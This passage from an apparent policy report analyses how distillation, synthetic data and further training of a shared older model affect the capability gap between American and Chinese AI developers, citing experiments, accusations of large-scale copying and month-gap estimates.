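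DeepSeek's result is harder to reconcile with the later one, because DeepSeek also trained on text. The quality of the reinforcement learning may explain much of the difference. Javaheri and colleagues ran their own tests on DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-weight model, and it scored 91.4. A strong reinforcement-learning run from the same base, called DAPO, scored 93.6, and a weaker run scored 85.1. The distilled model beat only the weaker run, so DeepSeek's own run may have been a weak one. These tests were also easier than AIME, and with all three scores between 85 and 94, there was little room for a difference to show.

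Length limits may have hurt distillation as well. When Javaheri and colleagues replaced their usual teacher with Qwen3-14B, a model known for long reasoning, their 7-billion-weight Qwen student's score fell from 80.1 to 54.4. The tests limited answers to 2,048 tokens, so a student that had copied its teacher's long reasoning could have run out of room before it reached an answer. The drop was small on the easiest test, from 89.0 to 83.5, and about 35 points on each of the two harder ones, which fits this explanation. It may also be that a weak student can't follow a much stronger teacher, and Javaheri and colleagues cite earlier work to support this.

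Distillation and reinforcement learning also improve different things. A model's accuracy is its chance of solving a problem in one attempt. Researchers also measure whether it solves a problem at least once in many attempts. In the Oxford-led experiments of Javaheri and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised accuracy more, and distillation did more to increase the number of problems the model could solve at least once. Reinforcement learning can reward only solutions that the model sometimes finds, so distillation gives it more solutions to reward. Qwen reports the same pattern for on-policy distillation, but the evidence is weak. With 64 attempts per problem, the distilled model solved 86.7% of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 83.3%, a difference of one problem.

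A sensible recipient would use both distillation and reinforcement learning, with distillation first. How much the teacher adds seems to depend on how good the student already is. Distillation before reinforcement learning added 6.2 points for Llama and 6.8 for Gemma, which began with very low scores. It added 1.3 points or less for the Qwen models, which were better at maths to start with. These are small models and easy tests, and the Qwen family is known to respond oddly to reinforcement learning. Still, the pattern suggests that a strong laboratory would gain less from an old teacher than a weak laboratory would.

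### Can a student pass its teacher?

Early attempts at distillation left the student well short of its teacher. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues (2023) trained models with up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the models as competitive with ChatGPT, but targeted tests showed that they had closed little or none of the gap on tasks that their training data didn't cover heavily. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style more than its ability.

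Later students did much better because they trained on more examples, started from stronger base models and learned from written reasoning instead of bare answers. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had a Qwen3 teacher with 235 billion weights answer the same questions twice, once with reasoning and once without. On general multiple-choice tests, students with 14 billion weights scored 90.4 after training on the reasoning and 82.3 after training on plain answers, while the teacher scored 95.4. The gap between the reasoning student and the teacher was wider on open-ended maths, where they scored 74.7 and 92.1. No student of any size outscored the teacher in any category.

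The 2023 warning about coverage also held up. A tiny student trained only on maths reasoning scored 8.2 on general open-ended questions, while one trained on mixed material scored 41.3. For students with 14 billion weights, the difference was only five points. A recipient that wants the old model's general ability has to question it on a wide range of subjects or use a large enough student.

The loss formula explains part of the ceiling. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so imitation alone does not train the student to surpass the teacher. Javaheri and colleagues tried a teacher of the same size as the student, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model that scored 82.2 after reinforcement learning. The student started from the same base model and reached 80.4.

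But nearly all of these students were smaller than their teachers or the same size. A recipient trying to catch up would instead use the old model to teach a larger or newer one. In the best-known test of this, Burns, Izmailov, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2023) trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2. When the training method let GPT-4 keep answers it was confident in, it reached roughly GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. It passed its teacher easily because it already had the ability and the poor examples only had to bring it out, but those examples also left it well short of what it could do with good supervision.

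Even among small students, a few outscore their teachers. Qwen3-30B-A3B learned from one or both of two larger models. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, it scored 89.5, above the larger models' 88.8 and 80.3. On AIME 2025 it scored 70.9, below their 72.9 and 81.5, as is more usual.

A recipient's teacher would also be weaker than the leader's current model, and it's unclear how much that would matter. Javaheri and colleagues ran a relevant experiment while studying a defence that deliberately spoils the teacher's output. With the teacher's accuracy cut by 30%, the smallest Qwen student scored 41.3 after reinforcement learning, no worse than the 40.6 it reached with an intact teacher. A Llama student scored 21.4 instead of 27.9, which was also below the 24.3 it reached with no teacher. This shows that a bad enough teacher can be worse than none, but it is only a loose guide because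 an old model's mistakes aren't deliberate.

### Text, tasks and grades written by a model

Distillation overlaps with the wider use of synthetic data. The older model can write, rewrite or grade the training material, and the new model doesn't have to imitate the older one.

A model can rewrite existing text for use in pre-training. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto, Bai and colleagues (2024) had a 7-billion-weight model rewrite noisy web pages in other styles, such as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. Small models trained on a mixture of original and rewritten pages learned about three times as fast. The facts still came from the original pages, and the rewriting only made them easier to learn.

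Alibaba has done this on a far larger scale, using its own previous generation of models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the company used a Qwen2.5 vision model to extract text from large numbers of PDF-like documents and another Qwen2.5 model to clean up the text, which yielded trillions of tokens. Other Qwen2.5 models wrote trillions more as textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code. The whole pre-training set came to 36 trillion tokens.

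Older models then helped with post-training. Qwen2.5-72B removed questions whose answers would be hard to check. It also removed questions it could answer without written reasoning, because they were too easy to be of much use in training. QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model, wrote several solutions to each remaining question. The team discarded solutions with wrong answers, obvious guessing or heavy repetition, and people reviewed the questions that QwQ always got wrong. In a later stage, Qwen2.5-72B graded the new model's answers against reference answers.

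The closest published parallel to an agreed lag is Alibaba's use of its previous generation of models to build Qwen3. The large Qwen3 base model beat the Qwen2.5-72B base model on all 15 tests that the team ran, and Qwen3-32B beat QwQ-32B, a model of the same size, on 17 of 23. But nobody has published how much of the improvement came from the older models' work. Qwen3 also had twice as much pre-training text as its predecessor and a better architecture. Alibaba was building on its own models, not catching up with another developer, so the example shows that older models are useful but not that they close a gap.

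Developers without an older model of their own can use another developer's. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, reportedly used the open-weight Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot, a Chinese company, to produce early training data for its model Inkling. A recipient of a shared model could do the same on a larger scale, though the two countries' roles would be reversed.

### Why checking matters more than the generator

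Synthetic data can be more reliable than the model that wrote it if something other than the model checks the results. Suppose a model solves a kind of programming problem correctly one time in five. If the recipient trained on all its attempts, 80% of the data would be wrong. If the recipient instead runs each program against a sound set of tests and keeps only those that pass, all the data is correct, and the model needs only about five attempts for each example kept. Proof-checking software does the same for mathematics, since it accepts a proof only if every step follows.

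A model can also check answers, but its errors matter more as the problems get harder. Suppose a grading model accepts every correct answer and one in twenty wrong answers. If the generator is right one time in five, about 17% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it is right one time in a hundred, about 83% are wrong. In programming and mathematics, where checks are strict and easy to run, the old model can produce data that is more reliable than its usual answers. It does much worse in fields such as strategy or medical judgement, where the only available grader may be another model.

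Tests written by a model can be wrong, or can pass a program that doesn't do what the task asked. Filtering also favours problems that the generator can already solve at least occasionally, because it removes every attempt at the others. Javaheri and colleagues gave their teachers 8, 32 or 64 attempts at each question and kept one correct answer. Eight attempts improved the students' scores by about one point, and 32 or 64 did slightly worse than eight. When the maths questions are easy and the teacher is usually right, there isn't much to filter out.

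A small amount of data can improve a model substantially if the model's answers are strictly checked. Qwen's main reinforcement-learning stage for reasoning used only 3,995 problems, each with an automatic check, and raised the largest model's score on AIME 2024 from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 training steps. A recipient is probably limited more by its ability to collect hard, varied and checkable problems than by the quality of the old model.

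### When repeated training degrades a model

Training on model output can also make a model worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on text the first one generated, and repeated the process. After several generations the output was nonsense, an effect they called *model collapse*.

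Models trained in turn on each other's output lose information because a sample of text never contains everything its source could produce. If a fact appears in 1% of real sentences, a sample of 100 sentences has about a 37% chance of missing it. If the sample misses it, the next model never learns the fact, and no later model in the chain can recover it. Rare material disappears first, and each model's mistakes become part of the next one's training data.

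The experiment threw away the real text after the first generation, which developers have no reason to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer, Dey and colleagues (2024) added each generation's output to the original data instead of replacing it, and the models stopped getting steadily worse. Alibaba similarly mixed its synthetic text with ordinary text. Outside checks also help by removing mistakes before the next model can learn them, but they don't restore rare facts.

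Model collapse is therefore unlikely to hold back a recipient. Under an agreed lag, the recipient gets a new teacher with each generation, and the leader will have trained that teacher on its own real data. The recipient's training data would therefore normally come directly from a model trained on real text. A recipient that repeatedly trained new models on the output of its own earlier ones would face more risk, but that risk exists without any sharing.

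### What this is worth to someone who has the weights

The surest gain is moving the ability into a model that takes less compute to run. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion of them per word. It roughly matched QwQ-32B, which uses all 32 billion, on AIME 2025 (70.9 and 69.5), GPQA (65.8 and 65.6) and LiveCodeBench (62.6 and 62.7). Distillation was one of several causes, since the newer model also had better pre-training. If a recipient could do the same with a shared model, it could run many more copies on the same chips, which matters to the side with fewer chips. This would mainly avoid wasting compute on an old, inefficient model. It wouldn't improve the recipient's relative position much, because the leader can shrink its models too.

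How the recipient uses its computing for training also matters if chips are scarce. Reasoning traces are 5 to 20 times longer than plain answers, so training on them takes correspondingly more computing. Boizard and colleagues found that, for the same computing, a larger student trained on plain answers usually matched or beat a smaller one trained on reasoning traces. The traces were worth the extra computing only on open-ended tasks with students of at least 7 billion weights. Training on plain answers first and then on a 25% share of reasoning traces gave most of the benefit.

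Distilling into a newer model matters more for the gap, because that is how the recipient might surpass the model it was given. Suppose the recipient has pre-trained a better base model than the leader's old one but lacks the leader's reinforcement-learning environments. Distillation passes on part of what the old model learned in them. If reaching the old model's level by reinforcement learning would take 100 units of computing, and distillation takes a tenth as much, as in Alibaba's test, the recipient saves 90 units. It still needs the full amount of computing to go beyond that level, where the old model's answers help little. A larger new model also needs its own pre-training, which those answers can't replace. The recipient could instead skip distillation and continue training the shared weights, but it would then be limited to the old model's size and pre-training.

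The shared model's value as a teacher also depends on how the agreed lag compares with the gap there would be without sharing. In the April 2026 example, a twelve-month lag would make o3 the shared model. Training a successor to Kimi K2.6 on o3's answers would help only in fields where o3 was still ahead, and might do harm elsewhere. With a four-month lag, the shared model would be GPT-5.2, whose answers could help the successor in almost every field.

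## What copying American models has been worth to Chinese developers

Chinese developers have collected output from current American models on a far larger scale than any published experiment, as paying customers and often under false names. Most figures for how much they collected come from the American companies that accuse them, and nobody has observed how good Chinese models would be without that output. Estimates of how many months it has saved them therefore depend heavily on assumptions.

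### The accusations and the evidence behind them

Anthropic published the most detailed accusation on 23 February 2026. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, summarised it for a US Senate committee in April. Anthropic linked more than 24,000 accounts and over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, all Chinese companies, and judged the exchanges to be attempts at distillation. OpenAI and Google had released similar but less detailed accounts. All three American companies called this a breach of contract because the purpose was to train competing models.

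Later counts were much larger. According to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators linked to Alibaba. In September, Anthropic said that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, over 151 million of them by Alibaba in three months, the Hindustan Times reported.

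These numbers come from Anthropic, the accuser, and SCSP labels them as lower bounds and as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic can count messages from accounts it finds suspicious, but it can't see whether anyone trained a model on them. Some of the growth since February may reflect better detection. The counts could also be too low, because Chinese resellers known as transfer stations offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that some of them sell their users' conversations as training data. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls this trade harder to stop than direct collection.

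At 1,000 tokens each, the 180 million messages would total 180 billion tokens, or about half a percent of the text that Alibaba used to pre-train Qwen3. That is far too little to replace pre-training but plenty for post-training. But the companies with more exchanges don't always have better models. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges in February's report and DeepSeek for only about 150,000, yet DeepSeek's V4 Pro was among the best Chinese models that spring. Either DeepSeek got most of its material elsewhere or volume matters less than the accusations suggest.

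Chinese documents provide evidence that doesn't depend on the accusers. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that in November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and building 10,750 training examples in two languages for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2025 to write training material in languages other than Chinese. Companies have since developed software to automate the work. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a developer pays for one expensive answer and can then use it repeatedly.

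Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, also relies on Chinese papers and concludes that distillation has become essential to the rise of Chinese models. The papers show that distillation is common, but the examples Reuters describes mostly concern small models and narrow skills, so they are weak evidence of how much the leading Chinese models gained.

According to a US official, Chinese officials at meetings in Chengdu in July defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. On 1 August the Communist Party's theory magazine, Qiushi, described distillation as a legitimate practice that keeps AI development open. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the American campaign against distillation as a way for Washington to align its own policymakers.

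The Chinese side has a point about distillation itself. CNAS, an American think tank that takes the threat seriously, notes that the non-profit Allen Institute for AI used distillation to build its open model Olmo 3 (CNAS, 2026). The American complaint is about unauthorised access, which would not arise if the leader shared the model deliberately.

### Converting copying into months

The most widely repeated estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. According to ChinaTalk, IFP puts the top American developers' AI computing power at about 16 times that of the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, that should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. IFP then estimates from scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments with R1, that distillation closes about 6.5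 months of that gap.

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares this gain to having four times as many chips. Both figures fit a simple rule:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(ratio of computing power)

Sixteen is four doublings, which gives 13 months. Four times as many chips is two doublings, which gives 6.5.

The result depends heavily on the ratio of 16. With the ratio of about seven that Bogaart and colleagues give, the rule produces a lead of about nine months, and copying would have to explain only about two and a half of those months to leave a gap of 6.5. IFP's comparison is probably better for this purpose because it compares leading developers, while Bogaart and colleagues compare countries, but its ratio is uncertain.

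The computing that distillation saves gives a rough check on IFP's estimate of 6.5 months. Reinforcement learning now takes roughly half of the computing needed to build a model at the leading American developers. If distillation cuts that half by 90%, as in Alibaba's test, the total falls from 100 units to 55. That is like having 1.8 times as many chips and is worth about 2.8 months under the rule. If reinforcement learning takes nine-tenths of the computing, the total falls to 19, and the saving is worth nearly eight months. IFP's estimate is near the top of that range. Alibaba also trained with the teacher's probabilities, so a paying customer of Claude would probably save less.

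Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. The Hindustan Times article that quotes him puts the present gap at three to six months, so distillation could be shortening it by almost that much. He also reasons from chips, but the article gives no calculation.

ChinaTalk estimated in December 2026 that China was six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow closely. The estimate covers every way of following. ChinaTalk bases the present gap mainly on Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. For the additional months China would fall behind, it uses IFP's figure of 6.5, though ChinaTalk's author suspects the true figure is somewhat larger. The author also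 thinks American developers' habit of holding models back adds about two months to their lead, which would bring the total to 15 or 16 months.

Anthropic has given a larger figure, saying that the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped both distillation and the evasion of chip controls. The figure doesn't separate the effects of the two measures, and Anthropic sells the models being copied and wants Congress to act.

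| Estimate | Gap now (months) | Gap without | What would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, in ChinaTalk | About 6.5 | 13 | Distillation |
| Khan, in the Hindustan Times | 3 to 6 | Almost 6 to 12 | Distillation |
| ChinaTalk | 6 to 7 | 13 to 14 | All close following |
| Anthropic | Not given | 12 to 24 | Distillation and evasion of chip controls |

The table has fewer independent estimates than rows, because ChinaTalk builds on IFP's estimate and 80,000 Hours repeats it. Three to seven months is a fair range for what copying has been worth, and the lower half of that range is at least as plausible as the upper half.

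### The other ways of following closely

Distillation is only one thing that a follower gains. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind another meets less wind. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, similarly divide Chinese capability into what comes from China's own chips, talent and data and what comes from the United States. A shared older model would add to some of these channels and leave the others unchanged:

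| Channel | What the follower gains | Would an older model's weights add to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Training data from a stronger model | Yes, if the old model is still stronger at something |
| Proven methods | Fewer failed experiments | A little, through the architecture |
| Bought task environments and data | The leader's training material at a lower price | No |
| Smuggled or rented chips | More computing | No |
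| Espionage and returning staff | Unpublished methods, perhaps weights | Hardly |
| American models as assistants | Faster research | Yes, if better than what it can already use |

Some of these gains come from waiting. ChinaTalk gives the example of two identical laboratories, one of which buys the same training environments a few months later for a tenth of the price and spends the savings elsewhere. Knowing that something is possible also helps. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers followed with their own. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

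Chinese developers also get substantial help from American chips, separately from copying models. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese firms bought more than a million of Nvidia's gaming and design cards in 2026 because the cards fall just under American export limits. One smuggling network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of AI chips. Tencent has a deal to rent top chips from the American company Oracle.

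The effects of copying and of access to American chips are hard to separate, even for a single model. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken illicitly from American developers, as McGuire recounts in the interview with Froman. If both claims are true, we can't tell from K3's scores how much either contributed.

This also exposes a problem in the IFP calculation. Subtracting the 6.5 months attributed to distillation from the 13-month lag expected from China's chip disadvantage leaves 6.5 months, which is close to the measured gap. That leaves no room for any gain from proven methods, bought environments or espionage, which is hard to believe. Either the chip disadvantage should have set China back more than 13 months, or distillation saved less than 6.5. ChinaTalk leans towards the first explanation. The second seems just as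 likely, since Chinese developers are good at getting results from few chips, although those methods spread to American developers too.

### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, an essay from June 2026, argues that distillation, or training on a stronger model's output, is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. It accepts that distillation is an efficient way to get a new model started on reasoning, especially early in training. Kyle Chan similarly argued in written testimony to a House committee in April that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and that Chinese developers have published real innovations. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several, along with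 engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The experiments described in the previous section give these sceptics some support. Distillation helped weak students far more than strong ones, and the leading Chinese developers are strong. The Hindustan Times cites a small DeepSeek model whose score on a maths test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's best model. That gain is large, but the student was small and started from a low score, unlike a leading developer's next flagship. IFP's use of the R1 experiments has the same problem, and Javaheri and colleagues' later results were less favourable to distillation than DeepSeek's.

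A weaker objection is that customers learn inefficiently because they see only text, not the probabilities the model used to choose each word. More samples make up for this, and with 180 million messages the loss of information can't be severe.

The history of the gap between the best American and Chinese models doesn't settle how much copying has helped, either. By SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch's index, the gap fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and was back at about nine by November 2025. It was therefore smallest about a year before Anthropic reported the first copying campaigns. Chinese developers may have copied just as heavily before anyone counted, but the figures don't show it. SCSP cautions that the narrowing gap can't be used to separate China's own progress from the effect of distillation.

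The best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the American ones since early 2025. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a regular cycle of copying and release explains this better than independent innovation does. That is probably right, but any steady flow of knowledge from leader to follower produces a stable gap, whether the knowledge travels through model output, published papers or staff who change jobs. Some Chinese models also call themselves Claude or ChatGPT. This suggests that American output got into their training data, possibly just from the open internet, but doesn't show how much it improved them.

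In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) asks policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict access to models. Measuring this directly would require comparing a leading Chinese model with a version of the same model trained without American output, and no published study has done so.

### The autumn of 2026 as a test

In autumn 2026, American developers made copying much harder. They closed a loophole, discovered in August, that had exposed their models' hidden reasoning, and Anthropic says its early results show a 90–99% fall in the data that distillers collect. If copying is worth several months, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen.

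The gap between open and closed models may have widened since the change. Before it, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that the best open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones, using data up to 1 September, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla also calculated that open models were improving faster, with the length of task they could complete doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. By November, Tom's Hardware was reporting that the gap could grow from between three and six months to as much as nine.

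That is weak evidence for the value of copying, because too much else changed in the same weeks. Stricter American rules on renting chips reportedly delayed Zhipu's releases, and they were evidently having an effect, because they left a lot of rental capacity in Asia unused. Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the new ones. American developers also released stronger models, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. The nine months are also a forecast of what would happen if the limits on distillation slowed Chinese developers further.

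The timing also fits badly. Chinese equivalents of new American models usually arrive about four to six months later, according to *The Imitation Trap*, an article in AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI. A model released in November would therefore have trained largely on material collected before the loophole closed. The tightening should mainly affect models released in early 2027, whereas losing rented chips can delay a release immediately.

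DeepSeek might eventually provide a cleaner comparison. It is moving its work to Huawei's Chinese-made chips, so the rental rules should affect it less, and The Information has reported that it is struggling with the American developers' hidden reasoning. If DeepSeek fell behind while its computing power held steady, that would suggest reduced distillation was the cause. But Huawei's chips are much weaker than Nvidia's newest, and changing hardware also causes delays.

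### Catching up and overtaking

Some observers compare China to a water-skier behind an American speedboat, who may briefly move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. An American model's output contains only what that model can do, and a Chinese developer can't start copying the model until it has access. If the American developer holds a model for two months before release and the Chinese developer takes four to six months to build its own version, it gains the copied abilities six to eight months after the American developer did. Copying faster shortens that delay but can't put the copier ahead.

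In 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told the company's AI division to stop distilling any model that ByteDance hadn't made. According to a paraphrase by the Chinese outlet LatePost, he reasoned that distillation reproduces what Claude can already do and would "at best, allow us to continually close the gap". The Information reported a different motive, avoiding trouble with the White House. The ban changed less than it might seem, because a 2023 policy already covered closed models. According to AI Under Heaven, ByteDance had distilled from OpenAI's products before the 2023 policy.

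Zhang acknowledged that doing without distillation was causing ByteDance to fall behind. This is the closest thing to a real-world experiment on a single company, and it suggests that copying helps a large and capable developer. It can't show how much, because ByteDance also differs from its rivals in other ways, such as having other income that lets it offer weaker models for a while.

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it closed the gap between originality and imitation. AI Under Heaven compares the situation with the Soviet Union's attempts to copy American microchips one for one, which left Soviet industry permanently behind.

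But the ceiling applies only to developers that do nothing except imitate. A White House memorandum of April 2026 claimed that models built by unauthorised distillation don't match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. A copier can add its own reinforcement learning to what it has copied and use the computing it saves for original research. It also starts that research from a higher level, so it needs a smaller breakthrough to get ahead.

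Every model at the frontier of Epoch's index since 2023 has been American. This fits the idea that a developer who copies stays behind the one it copies. But a large shortage of chips would produce the same result, so the record doesn't prove that copying itself holds China back.

The argument matters more if AI begins to improve itself with little human help. Researchers at Chinese laboratories suggest that self-improvement may need sophisticated infrastructure that distillers won't have, in which case copying would keep them behind. AI Under Heaven raises the opposite possibility, that a Chinese laboratory could distil a model able to improve itself, ending the leader's advantage and China's need to copy. An older model shared on a schedule would have this effect only if the leader's models could already improve themselves before the agreed lag began.

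### What carries over to a shared older model

A recipient with the weights would have a better source than any Chinese copier has had, but how much better depends on the field. When a developer uses Claude for programming, the files it edits and the tests it runs are visible, and the tests show whether the code works. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers have copied most, and come closest to the United States, in agentic coding. Weights would add less there than in mathematics, where the visible answer may be a single number and most of what there is to learn is in the reasoning. OpenAI considers hidden reasoning valuable enough that it ran an internal study, described in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, of how much more cyber skill a student model gains from the exact reasoning traces than from what customers can see.

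Chinese developers benefited mainly from copying current models. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. Under a twelve-month lag, a shared model would already be a year old, and distilling another model from it would take several more months. Copying may have been worth three to seven months to China, but that gain came from models that were ahead of the developers' own. A year-old model mostly would not be, so the same gain should not be added to the benefit of sharing one.

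An older model can still be a useful teacher for narrower purposes. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan published a paper on training a small model to coordinate several AI agents, using GPT-4o, released in May 2024, as the teacher. Chinese industrial policy also encourages small, cheap models for particular tasks, so a recipient with many factories might value a year-old model more than one would expect from its effect on the gap.

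A year-old model would help the recipient more if the leader also blocked copying of its current models. By ChinaTalk's figures, the recipient would then gain a month or two by running the shared model and more by learning from its reasoning. If the recipient instead kept its paid access to current American models, it would probably keep learning to code from those and use the shared model mainly to learn reasoning, since providers hide the reasoning of their current models.

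## Further training and added tools on the shared model

A recipient with the older model's weights can also get more out of the model by continuing pre-training on newer text, adding reinforcement learning, specializing it in one field, or building a better scaffold without changing the weights. AI companies do all of this with their own models and each other's open ones, so there is some evidence on how much these methods help, though nearly all of it concerns models a few months old.

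### Compute-equivalent gain

These improvements show up on different tests, which makes them hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them into a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. This is the factor by which the original training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score after an enhancement, and a model without the enhancement would need compute C′ to reach that score, then

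gain = C′ / C

Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion weights that researchers trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on tests of maths and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. On those tests, learning to use tools therefore improved the model as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The extra training used only about 0.1% of the compute used to train the model originally.

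Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed gave a gain above 5, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Some techniques need no training but use more compute when the model runs. For example, asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9 and took about ten times the compute per answer.

The measure exaggerates how much a model has improved overall. A calculator helps with sums, whereas 20 times the training compute would help with almost everything. OpenAI's early work on following instructions produced a gain above 3,900 on that skill but none on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and place little confidence in any single figure.

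The gain also depends on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore expresses it as a function f(C) instead of a single number, where the better method needs compute C/f(C) to match the older one at compute C. A technique might save half the compute on a small model and nine-tenths on a large one, so a gain measured in a small experiment may not hold for a frontier model.

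This report needs to convert gains in compute into months. The Institute for Progress's estimate of China's chip disadvantage implies 3.25 months for each doubling of compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, gives a faster rate. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every two months, though the estimate depends on weights that its author chose subjectively.

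| Compute-equivalent gain | Months, at 3.25 per doubling | Months, at MIRI's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 10.8 | 6.8 |

The three rows are the sizes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives for the improvements that leading companies discover. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, he says small improvements are frequent, medium ones occasional and very large ones rare.

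Reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to make a model think at length before answering, is the clearest recent example of a very large gain from further training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted a curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, its probable successor with reasoning training. On GPQA, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across several models and three tests of maths and science, the central estimate was 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. About half of the improvement came from the training and half from letting the model write more before answering, so each multiplied effective compute by roughly three. Around a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch examined showed essentially no improvement.

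### What each kind of training needs

Continued pre-training has the model predict more text, usually from one field. It needs a large, clean collection of that text and a cluster of closely connected chips. One developer cited by Davidson and colleagues trained a model further on cleaned scientific and mathematical writing, using about 10% of the original compute. The gain was about 5 on science tests and more than 67 on maths tests. New text would also teach a year-old model what has happened since its training data ended, including changes to the software that programmers use.

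Continued pre-training seems to make later reinforcement learning work better. Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, tested this on three copies of a small Qwen model, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). It gave the copies different amounts of continued pre-training on code and then the same reinforcement learning. The better a copy predicted Cursor's private code after pre-training, the more successful it was after reinforcement learning.

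Reinforcement learning needs tasks with automatic checks and somewhere to attempt them. Cursor's system could run hundreds of thousands of virtual computers in each cluster, each with a full programming environment. The chips don't all have to be in the same place. After each training step, Cursor used ordinary cloud storage to send only the changes to the weights to computers in the United States and Europe. For a model with a trillion weights, these changes took up a few gigabytes. A recipient that rents chips in several countries could do the same.

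The skill needed for further training is harder to obtain than the chips' layout might suggest. Cursor found that a common arithmetic shortcut in one low-precision number format made training break down after about a hundred steps. Its report lists 54 contributors, and the team had already built two earlier models. A company does not gain this experience by receiving a leader's weights.

Specialisation applies both kinds of training to one field and gives up improvement elsewhere. It suits a recipient with few chips, and a rival state could choose a field that matters to it. Programming and mathematics are the easiest choices because computers can check the answers.

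### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published its general model V3 on 26 December 2024. Less than a month later it published R1, which it made by further training V3's pre-trained base. DeepSeek reported that V3 scored 39.2 on AIME 2024, while R1 scored 79.8 and OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2. On GPQA, V3 scored 59.1, R1 scored 71.5 and o1 scored 75.7. OpenAI first showed o1 in September 2024, about four months before R1 came out.

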